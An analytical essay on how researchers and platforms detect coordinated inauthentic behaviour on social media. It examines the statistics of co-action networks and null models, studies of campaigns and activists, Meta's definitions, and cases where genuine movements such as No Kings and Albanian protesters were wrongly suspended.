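Cyabra treated quick replies to the same conversations as a sign of coordination. Most research on the subject also infers coordination from similar behaviour, but people can behave alike for several other reasons.

People who support the same cause tend to follow the same accounts and find the same jokes funny, so over a month they will repost many of the same things. A court verdict can set off thousands of posts in a minute from people whose only connection is that they heard the news. People also imitate one another, so a slogan can spread through a crowd without anyone organizing it. Ranking algorithms strengthen all of these effects, because a post at the top of a million feeds gets many reposts in a short time.

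None of this involves a plan, but the distinction between similar and coordinated behaviour is not always clear. A post that ends with "copy and paste this" is a kind of instruction, and many people who follow it will have no other connection to its writer.

### Building a co-action network

Researchers usually look for coordination with a co-action network, a graph that links two accounts when they do the same thing within a short time. The details vary, but the steps are roughly these:

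1. Choose a trace, meaning the kind of action to compare. Common choices are links, hashtags, reposts and identical text.
2. Connect accounts to items. The result is a table with a row for each account, a column for each link or post, and a mark wherever an account shared it.
3. Give rare items more weight. A common formula multiplies each mark by log(N ÷ n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item.
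4. Compare every pair of accounts. Some researchers count how often both shared the same item within a time window, such as a minute. Others compute the cosine similarity of the two rows, which is 1 if the accounts shared the same things in the same proportions and 0 if they had nothing in common.
5. Cut every link that is weaker than a threshold.
6. Run a clustering algorithm on whatever is left and report the clusters as coordinated groups.

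The weighting in step 3 makes rare posts count much more than popular ones. Among 10,000 accounts, a post that 1,000 of them shared gets a weight of 2.3, and a post that only 10 shared gets 6.9. Cosine similarity multiplies the two accounts' weights together, so having the rarer post in common counts nine times as much. The weighting is based on the fact that two strangers are much less likely to both share an obscure post than a popular one. But the members of a small tenants' association are not strangers, and they also share posts that nobody else has seen.

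If two accounts have each reposted only one post, and it was the same post, their cosine similarity is 1, however popular the post was. Researchers need to set a minimum level of activity, or they will link all the occasional users who shared the same popular post.

*Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (2021) notes that researchers use a time window partly to reduce the computing load, since comparing every post with every other post takes a lot of computation. Yet analysts also draw conclusions from the timing. Mannocci and colleagues write that tightly synchronized actions suggest premeditated organization, while irregular intervals might indicate something spontaneous. Eurovision News Spotlight's tutorial for journalists, *Unmasking the operators*, recommends looking for accounts that post the same link or niche hashtag within minutes of each other, "suggesting automation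 or central direction".

### Coincidences in a crowd without a plan

Suppose a movement has 2,000 supporters and its organizers publish 50 posts. Each supporter has a 20% chance of reposting each post, at a random moment in the hour after it appears. The supporters have made no agreement with each other, and each chooses independently.

For any one post, the probability that two given supporters both repost it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they do, the probability that they do so within 60 seconds of each other is 1 − (59/60)², or about 0.033. Multiplying the two gives p ≈ 0.00132, which is the chance that this pair coincides on this post. Over 50 posts, the chance of at least one coincidence is

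1 − (1 − p)^50 ≈ 0.064

Any one pair has only a 6.4% chance of coinciding at least once, but 2,000 people form 1,999,000 pairs, so about 128,000 pairs will do so. The binomial formula gives the number of pairs that coincide more often. The last column of the table uses the same example, except that everyone who reposts does so within ten minutes, perhaps because their phones alert them to new posts.

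| Coincidences within 60 seconds | Pairs, if reposts spread over an hour | Pairs, if reposts spread over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 128,000 | 634,000 |
| At least 2 | 4,100 | 111,000 |
| At least 3 | 86 | 13,200 |
| At least 5 | 0.02 | 81 |

An analyst who links accounts after one coincidence would find this movement densely connected. Requiring three coincidences still leaves 86 linked pairs, which could involve as many as 172 genuine people. Requiring five would link no one if reposts were spread over an hour, but would still link some people if the reposts came within ten minutes. Doubling the number of supporters roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so a threshold that is safe for a small movement can produce false links in a large one.

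The example understates the analyst's problem because it assumes that all the supporters are equally keen. Suppose that 40 of them have alerts switched on and repost all 50 posts, each at a random moment in the first two minutes. Any two of them will then coincide on about 37 of the 50 posts. Analysts using any reasonable threshold would flag these 40 accounts, even though they are just the movement's most devoted supporters and have no plan.

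### What a null model can and cannot remove

The calculation above is a simple null model, an estimate of how much similarity would arise without coordination. Researchers can build one from real data by repeatedly reassigning the reposts at random, while keeping the number each account made and the number each post received. If two accounts repost the same posts far more often in the real data than in the shuffled versions, chance is a poor explanation for the overlap.

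A related method compares each link with the account's other links. Nizzoli and colleagues used a filter of this kind, which Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani had proposed in 2009. If an account has k links and one carries a share s of their total weight, the probability of a share at least that large arising by chance is (1 − s)^(k − 1). For an account with ten links, a link carrying half the weight has a probability of 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, so the filter keeps it. A link carrying a tenth of the weight has a probability of 0.39, so the filter removes it. Unlike a fixed threshold, this filter can keep a weak link if it stands out among an account's other links.

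A null model accounts only for the causes of similarity that the researcher built into it. Shuffling that preserves activity and popularity accounts for busy people and famous posts. It doesn't account for taste, since it can assign a steakhouse's post to a vegan, or for timing, unless the researcher preserves that too. In the ten-minute version of the example, an analyst whose null model spread reposts over an hour would expect 86 pairs with three coincidences and find about 13,200. The difference would be overwhelmingly significant, but it would arise because people with phones repost soon after a post appears.

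When a test rejects the null model, it shows that the accounts did not act independently in the way the model assumed, but there was no good reason to expect such independence in a movement.

Researchers can build stricter null models, for example by shuffling reposts only among people with similar politics and within the same few minutes. This excludes more of the similarity that arises without coordination, but also some that comes from real coordination. If an operation's accounts pose as supporters and post during a surge of activity, they will look like ordinary supporters. Researchers outside the platform also cannot account for its ranking algorithm, because only the platform knows which posts each user saw.

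The field also has few examples to calibrate against. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) points out that public data on real campaigns is very limited and gives little idea of what inauthentic coordination looks like. It recommends using software to narrow the search to anomalous accounts, which people then study by hand.

### A test against legislators and academics

Vargas and colleagues tested whether co-action networks can tell a disinformation campaign from a legitimate community. They used ten campaigns that Twitter had taken down and published, most of which the company had linked to a state. Earlier studies had compared campaigns with random users, who have little reason to act alike. Vargas and colleagues thought this comparison too easy and collected four communities instead: 527 accounts from the US Congress, 568 from the UK Parliament, 818 belonging to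 academics and professionals in computer security, and 543 chosen roughly at random.

They built six networks for each group and each day. One linked accounts that retweeted each other. The others linked accounts that, within one minute, had posted the same text, hashtag, mention or link, or had both retweeted. They summarized each network in seven numbers, such as the number of accounts and the average number of connections per account. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on these 42 numbers from the previous 60 days. In a weekly version, each day's numbers covered the whole preceding week.

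The researchers tested the classifier on groups it had seen in training and then, closer to what an analyst faces, on campaigns and communities that were both new to it. They ran each test with two mixes of data, repeating the four legitimate communities to make up the numbers. The weekly results were:

| Campaigns : legitimate groups | Precision, familiar groups | Precision, new groups | Sensitivity, new groups |
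|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 15 | 0.985 | 0.602 | 0.877 |
| 2 : 18 | 0.980 | 0.283 | 0.715 |

(The paper's text describes a fall in precision from 0.985 to 0.641, but the second figure comes from the daily version. Comparing weekly results with weekly results makes the fall slightly worse.)

When campaigns were rarer than legitimate groups, as they surely are on a real platform, more than two-thirds of the alarms on new groups were false. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the classifier raised false alarms in at least a fifth of the weeks it examined from legitimate groups. At that error rate, if one community in a hundred were a campaign, about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

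Vargas and colleagues found that this happened partly because the campaigns had little in common. The Saudi accounts posted identical tweets for most of 2018 and then stopped, while the Turkish accounts used a steady mix of tactics throughout. When the researchers plotted the data, each campaign formed its own cluster with little overlap, so learning to recognize two campaigns did little to help recognize a third.

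Legitimate groups also looked like campaigns on some days. The researchers examined the ten days that the classifier most often got wrong and could explain three: Congress reacting to the State of the Union address in February 2019, Congress reacting to the president's declaration of a national emergency later that month, and Parliament marking Remembrance Sunday. They found no event behind the other seven, which were fairly quiet days with a mix of kinds of co-action. Most of the errors in any given run fell outside these ten days, so major events explain only some of the errors.

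The classifier had also learned to treat large, well-connected retweet networks as a sign of legitimacy, because the legitimate communities mostly retweeted. In most of the other networks, it treated dense connections as a sign of a campaign. This crude rule is worrying for movements, since activists often ask supporters to post ready-made texts as their own instead of retweeting. A classifier trained mostly on members of Congress would probably count such posts as evidence of a campaign.

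Vargas and colleagues did not include activists or fandoms in their study. They suggest that activists probably behave like the political communities they studied, and they claim that the security researchers can stand in for people with any shared interest, including fans of the same sports team. This seems optimistic, because academics promoting a paper do not usually try to make it trend by a set time, as activists and fans sometimes do. Nizzoli and colleagues nevertheless later cited the study as showing that such methods cannot distinguish inauthentic coordination from the behaviour of activists and fandoms.

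The good results on familiar groups are still useful, because a platform that has already identified an operation could use a classifier like this to detect when the same operation continues. The researchers say the method needs more work before anyone uses it at scale, and that forcing a yes-or-no answer can exaggerate the number of accounts in disinformation campaigns.

### Degrees of coordination

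Nizzoli and colleagues measured coordination as a matter of degree rather than as present or absent. In their study of the 2019 British election, they took the 1% of users who retweeted most, 10,782 accounts, and compared which tweets each had retweeted over the month. They gave more weight to unpopular tweets because they regarded sharing those as much more suspicious. They then raised the threshold for link strength in small steps and recorded how long each community stayed connected as the weaker links were removed. A coordination score of 0.9 means that a group stays connected when only the strongest tenth of the links remain.

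The supporters of the main parties formed large communities, each with a small, tightly linked core and a much looser crowd around it. Small groups had the highest scores. People protesting against the loan charge, a tax on a form of disguised pay, scored about 0.9. Campaigners for women born in the 1950s, who lost out when the state pension age rose, scored about 0.8. A cluster of accounts attacking the Labour Party over antisemitism scored about 0.55 and was also unusually dense.

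The first two are groups one would expect to organize, and Nizzoli and colleagues call them highly organized activists. But the weighting probably contributed to their scores. People campaigning about one tax or one pension rule share tweets that hardly anyone else shares, and the method treats this as the strongest evidence of coordination. A few people who cared about the same obscure grievance would also have scored high, even if they had never communicated.

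Among the pension campaigners, the share of accounts that Twitter had suspended fell as the coordination score rose. Nizzoli and colleagues suggest that this may indicate an authentic grassroots initiative.

The study also shows how much results can depend on the similarity threshold. When Nizzoli and colleagues applied an earlier method's threshold of 0.9 to their election data, six links remained. At 0.7 and 0.5, more groups appeared, but the Conservative cluster expanded much more than the Labour cluster or the pension campaigners. An analyst who changes the threshold could therefore inadvertently make one party look more coordinated relative to the other.

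Measuring coordination on a sliding scale is an improvement, but it does not answer the main question. Nizzoli and colleagues conclude that every online community has some coordination. They define coordination as similarity, so they were almost certain to find this. They say plainly that their method does not distinguish authentic from inauthentic coordination.

### K-pop fans

Fans of Korean pop groups are a good test for all of these methods because they are easily mistaken for the accounts the methods are meant to detect. Before a new release or a singer's birthday, fans often agree on a hashtag and a starting time, share ready-made posts, and publish them by the thousand to get the hashtag trending. Many also use a singer's picture instead of their own as a profile photo.

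If 5,000 fans post an agreed hashtag at random moments in the ten minutes after the agreed hour, about 19% of all pairs will post within a minute of each other, producing about 2.4 million links in a single evening. If the same fans do this on three occasions, about 86,000 pairs will post within a minute of each other every time.

A detector is right to call these fans coordinated, though not inauthentic. But when a group releases a song without warning, the same fans will post its title within the same minute, and calling them coordinated would be wrong because they are only reacting to the release. The network from that evening could look almost identical to the one from the coordinated evening.

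Ordinary publicity can produce the same pattern. Carnegie Mellon University describes a co-action network in which the local accounts of the broadcaster 7News form their own cluster because they share the same links, mentions and hashtags.

*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) says that as covert operations become more numerous, platforms and law enforcement agencies will need to be able to dismiss "harmless fan campaigns". It lists separating grassroots movements from astroturfing as future work, so the method finds groups that act alike but does not determine which kind they are.

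### The case for co-action evidence

Defenders of these methods can reply that most of the errors above come from weak traces or low thresholds, which nobody has to use. The coincidence calculation partly supports them. Suppose someone uses a script to make 20 accounts repost the same ten of the organizers' posts within a few seconds. All 190 pairs of these accounts will coincide ten times. Among the 2,000 ordinary supporters, the chance that at least one pair coincides ten times is about one in 100,000, even if they all repost within ten minutes. Repeated coincidence therefore separates the scripted accounts very well from ordinary supporters, but not from the 40 devotees who repost everything.

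Detectors can avoid mistaking some devoted users for coordinated accounts by looking for rare traces. Two people acting independently may well choose the same hashtag after a verdict, but they are unlikely to choose the same five hashtags in the same unusual order, and even less likely to do so every day for a month. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco et al., 2020) builds networks from traces such as images, sequences of hashtags, retweets and the identities that accounts used. It presents five case studies of influence campaigns, including ones related to US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and the manipulation of cryptocurrency prices, and reports networks of coordinated accounts in each.

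These are real achievements, and bot detectors that look at one account at a time could easily have missed such networks. The researchers are also careful to say that their method finds accounts that are "likely coordinated". But they chose cases where they had reason to expect a campaign, so their results show that the method can detect operations, not how many innocent groups the same settings would pick out in a movement without one.

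A rare trace is also better evidence that posts share a source than that one operator runs the accounts. If a thousand accounts post a paragraph with the same spelling mistake, the text almost certainly came from one source, but different people may have copied it independently.

In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) first check whether an overall result, such as the spread of a product's star ratings, looks wrong, without considering who took part. They then look for accounts that keep turning up where the results look wrong.

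The first step needs calibration, because small samples look odd by chance. If half of all ratings are normally positive, the positive share among ten honest ratings will be off by about 12 percentage points on average. Among 1,000 honest ratings it will be off by a little over 1 point. A method that simply added up these deviations would slowly build a case against everybody. Guo and colleagues therefore subtract the deviation that chance alone would produce:

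evidence = observed distance from normal − distance expected by chance

The evidence for each period averages zero when there is no manipulation. An account's score is the sum of the evidence from every period in which it took part, counted once for each of its actions. A busy but honest account should score near zero, because the positive and negative values tend to cancel. The score of an account in a manipulation campaign should climb, because the account appears mainly when the results are distorted.

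The test used old Amazon reviews with simulated manipulators added. When the manipulation was spread over many identities, the score did no better than chance at ranking a fake account above a genuine one. Its success rate rose to about 80% as each identity was reused for more of the same manipulated reviews. Another test compared manipulators with accounts that had identical activity histories but took part in untouched versions of the data. The score picked out the manipulator 74% of the time, while a simple count of activity did no better than chance. On a mixture of attacks, adding the score to a measure of repeated co-action raised performance from 75% to 87%, which suggests that the two measures detect different things.

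When the method is applied to a movement, its results depend heavily on what counts as normal. On the day of a mass protest, reactions to a politician's posts will be very different from those on an ordinary day, and this distortion will be genuine. The most committed protesters will be present at every such distortion, so their scores will rise just as a manipulator's would. Guo and colleagues recognize the general difficulty. They leave shifts in normal behaviour over time outside the scope of their method, recommend giving no verdict where normal activity is poorly understood, and say that a positive result does not by itself establish coordination, intent or responsibility. Most detectors come with less caution than this, but anyone using the method on a movement would have to follow the advice.

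### Iran in the comment sections

Most of these difficulties arose in *Manufactured debate*, a European investigation published by Eurovision News Spotlight in July 2026. Public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments posted on nine outlets' Instagram and Facebook accounts between April 2025 and March 2026. Iran, where protests against the government grew from January 2026, drew more of what the investigation calls "coordinated inauthentic activity" than any other topic.

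The largest coordinated community in the data supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Its accounts left tens of thousands of comments and used the same hashtags. Many also pasted nearly identical text about the government's internet shutdown, and that text had probably circulated in messaging apps. This group was the most conspicuous by the usual measures of co-action, but most of the broadcasters that found it judged that the majority of its accounts probably belonged to real members of the Iranian diaspora.

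These comments included a misspelled hashtag in which "Iran" began with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. It appeared in the comment sections of at least six broadcasters. Hundreds of people would not make that mistake separately, so the hashtag shows that the accounts drew on a common text. The two letters look identical in many fonts, so anyone who copied the hashtag would have copied the mistake without seeing it. The Austrian broadcaster ORF found the same version on Telegram but could not trace its origin. The evidence is equally consistent with a diaspora group chat and a command centre.

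The investigation also found networks that looked different. On 24 January 2026, more than 200 accounts posted the same sentence under a post by the German news programme Tagesschau, expressing hope that every demonstrator in Iran would be harshly punished. More than 190 of these comments arrived within one minute. In March, 153 of the 414 comments under a post by another German programme, ZDFheute, contained an identical call for Muslims to take violent revenge on the West. Most of these were also posted within a minute.

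The diaspora campaigners and the fake networks both posted identical text, so this did not distinguish them. IIBSA's *Influence Campaign and Bot Networks in Support of the Iranian Regime* partly explains how they were told apart. IIBSA, an institute that studies antisemitism, helped to analyse the 4.2 million comments from Tagesschau. Besides repetition and narrow time windows, its report lists signs in the profiles: new accounts, long numbers in the names, few followers and hardly any original posts. The accounts in the January burst matched this description and showed signs of being in India, like the accounts in an earlier spam operation.

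Each of these signs is weak alone. Many ordinary users have numbers in their names, as the Botometer logs showed, and people who join a protest movement may open an account to do so. An IIBSA researcher said of the identical comments that "no human types like that", which is true, but a person could have pasted them. Together, the signs are much stronger evidence. For the January burst to be genuine, almost 200 people with new and nearly empty accounts, apparently in India, would have had to paste the same German sentence under the same post within 60 seconds. A fan club could manage the timing, but it would be hard to explain why so many of its members had accounts like these.

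For the diaspora, the separation relied more on judgement. Eurovision News Spotlight gives no thresholds for linking accounts and no error rates, and it does not describe contacting a sample of the pro-Pahlavi commenters to find out who they were. Some evidence was ambiguous. The Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo noticed accounts that changed their names within two weeks and later deleted posts. Fake accounts do this, but exiles afraid for their relatives in Iran might too.

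The community could have included both real people and automated accounts. Tagesschau found apparently automated activity in it, with comments containing the words "King Reza Pahlavi" appearing within minutes of one another. Alberto Fittarelli, a disinformation expert at the University of Toronto, told ORF that real people largely lead the pro-Pahlavi movement online, supported by obvious bots and a grey area of accounts that are probably real but highly coordinated across platforms. That description seems more useful than any single label, although he gave no figures for the size of each part.

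The investigation did not determine who was behind any of the messages, and the report includes this limitation. The summary is less careful because it ranks Iran first for coordinated inauthentic activity, apparently counting the largest community in the data, which most of the broadcasters had judged to consist mainly of real people. Readers cannot tell from the published figures whether Iran would still rank first without that community.

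## When genuine groups are judged inauthentic

Eurovision's investigators apparently included a community of mostly real people in a total for "coordinated inauthentic activity". The phrase comes from Facebook's rules, which were never meant to cover people who merely post similar content.

### What the rules forbid

In 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, said that coordinated inauthentic behaviour is when groups of pages or people "mislead others about who they are or what they are doing". Grégoire (2021), in *The Impact Assessment*, quotes this definition and points out that it doesn't depend on whether the posts are true. The rule can therefore apply to a network of invented people posting accurate news, but not to someone who posts nonsense under his own name.

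The last part of Gleicher's definition is very broad. It covers the teenagers who reserved seats in Tulsa, because they misled others about what they were doing, and it covers anyone who plans a surprise protest. Facebook later narrowed the rule to cases involving fake accounts. By 2025 Meta's policy on inauthentic behaviour covered networks of inauthentic accounts or pages that the same people control and use to deceive Meta or its users, or to evade enforcement. Meta reserved the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for especially sophisticated cases, in which fake accounts are central and the operators try to avoid detection.

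This wording protects people who campaign together under their own names, which is most of what a movement does. That protection is needed because Facebook's 2021 *Threat Report* defined an influence operation much more loosely, as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". CJR says plenty of posts in private groups about politics, fitness or beauty products could fit that definition. It also cites the researcher Shannon McGregor, who says election campaigns routinely enlist supporters in coordinated posting.

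In a 2020 essay for Slate, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that the line was unclear because coordination and authenticity are both matters of degree, and Facebook had not explained how much coordination or how little authenticity would break the rule. Requiring fake accounts for a violation partly answers her objection, since a company can at least try to establish whether an account is fake. But it doesn't settle whether an account is fake when a real person runs it under another name, or runs three of them.

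Other platforms use different criteria, and Grégoire complains that they have no agreed definition. Researchers have adopted the term anyway, without access to Meta's evidence. In *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) trace how the term passed from Meta's rules into academic work, and warn of false positives, silenced activism and opaque enforcement.

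### What the platform sees

A platform can see which device and network address an account logs in from, and which phone number or email its owner registered. It also has records of who has administered a page and when, and whose card paid for the advertisements. Two accounts that never post about the same subject may share a phone, and no outsider could find that link, however good their co-action network. Facebook's own records showed that an Internet Research Agency account had administered the "Resisters" page for seven minutes.

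The operators of the pages that Facebook removed in July 2018 hid their locations with virtual private networks (VPNs), used internet phone services, and paid other people to buy their advertisements.

Activists also share network addresses and devices. In a country that blocks social media, thousands may connect through the same VPN, sharing an address with one another and with any spammer who uses it. Mobile phone companies often put many customers behind one address. Volunteers share the computer in a campaign office, and demonstrators whose phones have died borrow a friend's. Login records are therefore good evidence that accounts share a device or a connection, but they aren't enough on their own to show that anyone meant to deceive.

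Grégoire describes a set of checks that EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, designed for people without access to platform data. One is to look for implausible numbers. For example, Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found videos from the Chinese network Spamouflage with more likes than views. This is strong evidence that someone manipulated the figures, but that person may be a hostile outsider, who can buy likes for somebody else's video.

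Other checks compare an account's numbers with what is normal. According to Grégoire, a sudden rise in likes or a post that does far better than average is suspicious. Very low figures also count as suspicious. In a pro-government Serbian network that Twitter took down, 3,244 of 8,558 accounts had never received a reaction. These signs are weak evidence against a movement, because a protest also produces sudden rises and most people who join one have few followers.

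Outsiders can also use public data to clear a movement of suspicion. In spring 2020, Graphika and the Philippine news site Rappler used a sample of 15,000 tweets to study how people on Twitter responded to President Duterte's speeches. Graphika judged the criticism of him organic. Most critics belonged to entertainment and culture communities, which were less densely connected than political operations usually are. About 80% of the accounts had more than 100 followers, and over 60% had used the hashtag #OustDuterte only once. The most retweeted posts came from ordinary users.

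The variety of communities seems the strongest of these reasons, since an operator would have to fake a wide range of interests to reproduce it. Using the hashtag only once is good evidence that those people were casual critics, but a committed activist would use it every day and fail that test. Grégoire notes that the point about ordinary users can also suggest inauthenticity, because EU DisinfoLab had found a campaign in which an obscure source posted first and a larger account then amplified the post. He says that assessing inauthenticity means "entering a world of false positives", and that only humans can weed them out.

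### Pseudonyms, several pages and form letters

In 2010 Wael Ghonim, a Google employee, anonymously ran a Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said", named after a young Egyptian whom police had beaten to death. That November, shortly before a parliamentary election, Facebook took the page down because he ran it from a profile with an invented name. Ghonim writes in his memoir *Revolution 2.0* (2012) that the page came back after a woman in the United States agreed to be its administrator under her real name. Two months later the page helped call the protests that brought down President Mubarak.

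Facebook was right that the profile broke its rule on names. But the page's followers knew that the administrator was hiding and could guess why, so hardly any of them were deceived about anything that mattered to them.

Hiding your identity is different from pretending to be someone else, especially when the pretence changes how much support a cause seems to have. A dissident who uses one pseudonym still counts as one supporter, but if she runs 50 accounts that agree with each other, readers will think 50 people support the cause. Gleicher's wording covers both cases, although only the second is astroturfing.

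The same test helps with an organizer who runs several pages. An organizer with a page for each of six towns misleads nobody if every page lists the same contact address. Presenting the pages as six independent groups that have each decided to support a march would be misleading, even though the posts could be identical in both cases.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these is happening. Grégoire says EU DisinfoLab found that the Twitter button on the website of an organization for Pakistani women led to the account of a supposedly separate organization, whose own button led back to the first. The researchers concluded that the same people probably ran both. A web designer working for two unrelated organizations might link to the wrong account once, but is less likely to do so on both websites. Even so, the buttons are stronger evidence that the same people built the websites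 than that they controlled both organizations.

A form letter campaign is genuine if the people named on the letters agreed to send them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general's report *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies sent 8.5 million, mostly in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. On the other side of the debate, a 19-year-old student used software to send more than 7.7 million under invented names.

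Advocacy groups had also supplied ready-made letters to people who chose to sign them, so repeated wording could not distinguish the fake comments from the genuine ones. The investigators had legal powers to demand records from the firms involved and could find out how the firms had obtained the names. A researcher with only the text would have had to contact a sample of the signatories and ask whether they had agreed to sign.

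### Supporters who post a chatbot's words

Form letters are easy to recognize, but posts written by a chatbot are less so. When supporters each ask a chatbot to write a post, the posts differ but still resemble one another, even if no supporter knows that the others did the same.

Suppose a post consists of five phrases: an opening, a complaint, a demand, a slogan and a closing line. People who write their own posts pick each phrase from 50 equally likely options. The chatbot strongly prefers certain wording and picks from only four. An analyst links two accounts if at least three of their five phrases match. With p as the chance that two posts share any given phrase, the chance of a link is

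10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For people writing for themselves, p is 1/50 and the chance of a link is about 0.00008. For chatbot users, p is 1/4 and the chance is about 0.104. Among 1,000 independent supporters, who form 499,500 pairs, there would be about 39 links if everyone wrote for themselves and about 51,700 if everyone used the chatbot. If half of them used it, there would be about 12,900.

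The numbers are invented, but the effect is real. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. The stories written with the model's help were more similar to one another than those written without it. Posts by supporters of one cause would probably differ even less, since the supporters would all be asking for much the same post.

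An analyst might try to deal with this by running the posts through a detector of AI-written text, but early detectors often misjudged writing by non-native English speakers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors classified 61% of these essays as AI-written, although they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. They relied heavily on predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the share flagged fell to about 12%.

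Some newer detectors are much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that one commercial product wrongly flagged very few human texts, while an open-source detector flagged a large share of them. The commercial product's low error rate may not carry over to protest posts, which are short, full of slogans and often written in a second language.

Even a correct finding that a post is AI-written does not show that it is part of a coordinated operation. Someone who asks a chatbot for three sentences against a dam, reads them and posts them under her own name has misled nobody about who she is or whether she opposes the dam. Many politicians likewise have never written their own speeches. AI-written text is evidence of an operation only when combined with other evidence, such as signs that one person posted it from many accounts.

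Someone running an inauthentic campaign can tell a chatbot to make every post sound different. Where this works, detection based on text similarity will be more likely to flag honest supporters who posted a chatbot's first draft than the campaign's operator.

### The No Kings suspension

Instagram suspended the No Kings Coalition, a genuine group, on 17 October 2026 because of how its account behaved. Legum points out that Meta's two explanations differ. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, first blamed frequent posting, which the coalition denied, and a day later blamed a Claude tool that had been reading pages at about four times the normal rate.

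The second explanation fits the coalition's account better, because a tool can read thousands of pages without posting anything. But nobody outside Meta can verify that explanation. A fourfold rise means little without the starting figure, which Stone did not give. He also did not say what the tool was doing. If the coalition's staff were running it, they could have been following reports from nearly 3,000 events, which would be sensible for an organizer. An outsider with access to the account could have been copying data. Meta has good reason to stop this, but it could have slowed or blocked the requests and left the page up.

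Meta was wrong about automation in this case, but it never accused the coalition of using fake accounts or misleading anyone. In Stone's second version, the suspicious activity was not visible to the public. According to Business Standard, an automated review found about an hour later that the account should not have been taken down. The organizers regained full access at 5:33 p.m., about four hours after losing it. They had planned the day around early voting, and Legum calls the account the organization's "biggest megaphone".

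*No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* (DeFrank, 2026) reports the coalition's demand that Meta answer for the suspension and make sure it never happens again "to any account". A detector could meet that demand only by letting nearly everything through. Meta could more easily require a person to approve the suspension of a large, long-established account on a day for which the account has announced a national event.

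Some critics did not believe the suspension was a mistake. The advocacy group Common Cause called it corporate censorship. Legum places it in a series of "errors" that affected critics of President Trump, including restrictions on the accounts of Brazil's President Lula, which Meta blamed on technical glitches. He also lists Meta's donations to Trump's inauguration and ballroom. He asked Meta whether the administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, but it did not answer that question. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports similar accusations from Germany, where critics say Meta's unexplained suspensions often hit queer and progressive accounts.

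A list of mistakes against one side cannot establish bias without a comparable list for the other side, though the suspicion of bias is understandable and Meta made it worse by changing its explanation. If automated systems mistakenly suspend very active accounts, the side that is protesting will have more accounts wrongly suspended, even if nobody at Meta intends it. Testing for bias would require comparing error rates for equally active accounts with different politics, and only Meta has the data to do that.

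### Albania's protest accounts

Six weeks earlier, Instagram had closed accounts belonging to a protest movement in Albania. Demonstrators had been protesting for nearly 100 days against a luxury resort planned by the company of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, and had begun to demand that Prime Minister Edi Rama resign. OBCT's *Albania, voices of the "Flamingo Revolution" face online attacks and account shutdowns* (2026) reports that the trouble began when people could not publish joint posts with a protest page through Instagram's "collab" feature. Within days, Instagram was removing posts and restricting accounts.

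Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the account closures. *Publikojnë aktivitetet e protestës, mbyllen profilet në "Instagram" të 23 personave* (2026), a report on Albeu.com, gives 23, including the accounts of Agron Shehaj, who leads an opposition party, and Gent Progni, an IT expert. InternetUA's *Meta блокує акаунти албанців, які протестують проти курорту, пов’язаного з зятем Трампа* (2026), based on a Politico story, reports dozens and quotes Shehaj as saying that hundreds had disappeared overnight. Meta told Politico that it was reviewing the cases and had restored some accounts removed by mistake. Some users who regained access still could not livestream, or believed that Instagram was showing their posts to fewer people without telling them.

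Sandro Gozi, an Italian member of the European Parliament, argued that when dozens of accounts from one protest vanish almost at once, nobody can treat it as merely a technical problem. His argument applies co-action reasoning to the platform itself and has the same weakness. The timing makes a common cause likely, but that cause could be a government request, a faulty filter or a group of people filing complaints.

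The third possibility has some support. According to Skai.gr's *H Meta μπλοκάρει λογαριασμούς στο Instagram που αντιδρούν στο τουριστικό project* (2026), users received copyright notices even for material they had created or filmed themselves. False claims would produce such notices, which a spam filter would not normally send. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*, a press release from a group that campaigns against online censorship, attributes the closures to coordinated attacks. The European Federation of Journalists' *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation* (2026), an appeal made with other press-freedom groups, describes them similarly.

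People can apparently buy such attacks. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a Florida lawsuit between two publishers of photo books about dog breeds. One accuses the other of hiring a man who filed false copyright notices with Meta in the victim's own name. Meta warns users that it closes the accounts of repeat infringers "when appropriate", so a few false notices can threaten an account. The man allegedly offered to withdraw the notices and reveal his client if the victim took its pages down for 30 hours, which would let him collect his fee.

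The lawsuit has no known connection with Albania and its claims are still allegations, but it does show how the attack would work. Nobody has publicly identified who filed the Albanian notices, and Shehaj's suggestion that governments exploit the rules in this way is not evidence that Rama's government did. If the campaigners are right, though, Meta made both kinds of error at once by missing a coordinated operation and punishing its targets.

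### Earlier mistakes, and X's country labels

In the spring of 2020, Tunisian activists, bloggers and journalists found that Facebook had disabled their accounts, about 60 by their count. Facebook blamed a technical error and restored some of the accounts. In early June it announced that it had removed a large network run by a Tunisian public relations firm, which had used fake accounts to influence politics in several African countries. The timing made people wonder whether Facebook had disabled the activists' accounts as part of that investigation, but Facebook did not say so.

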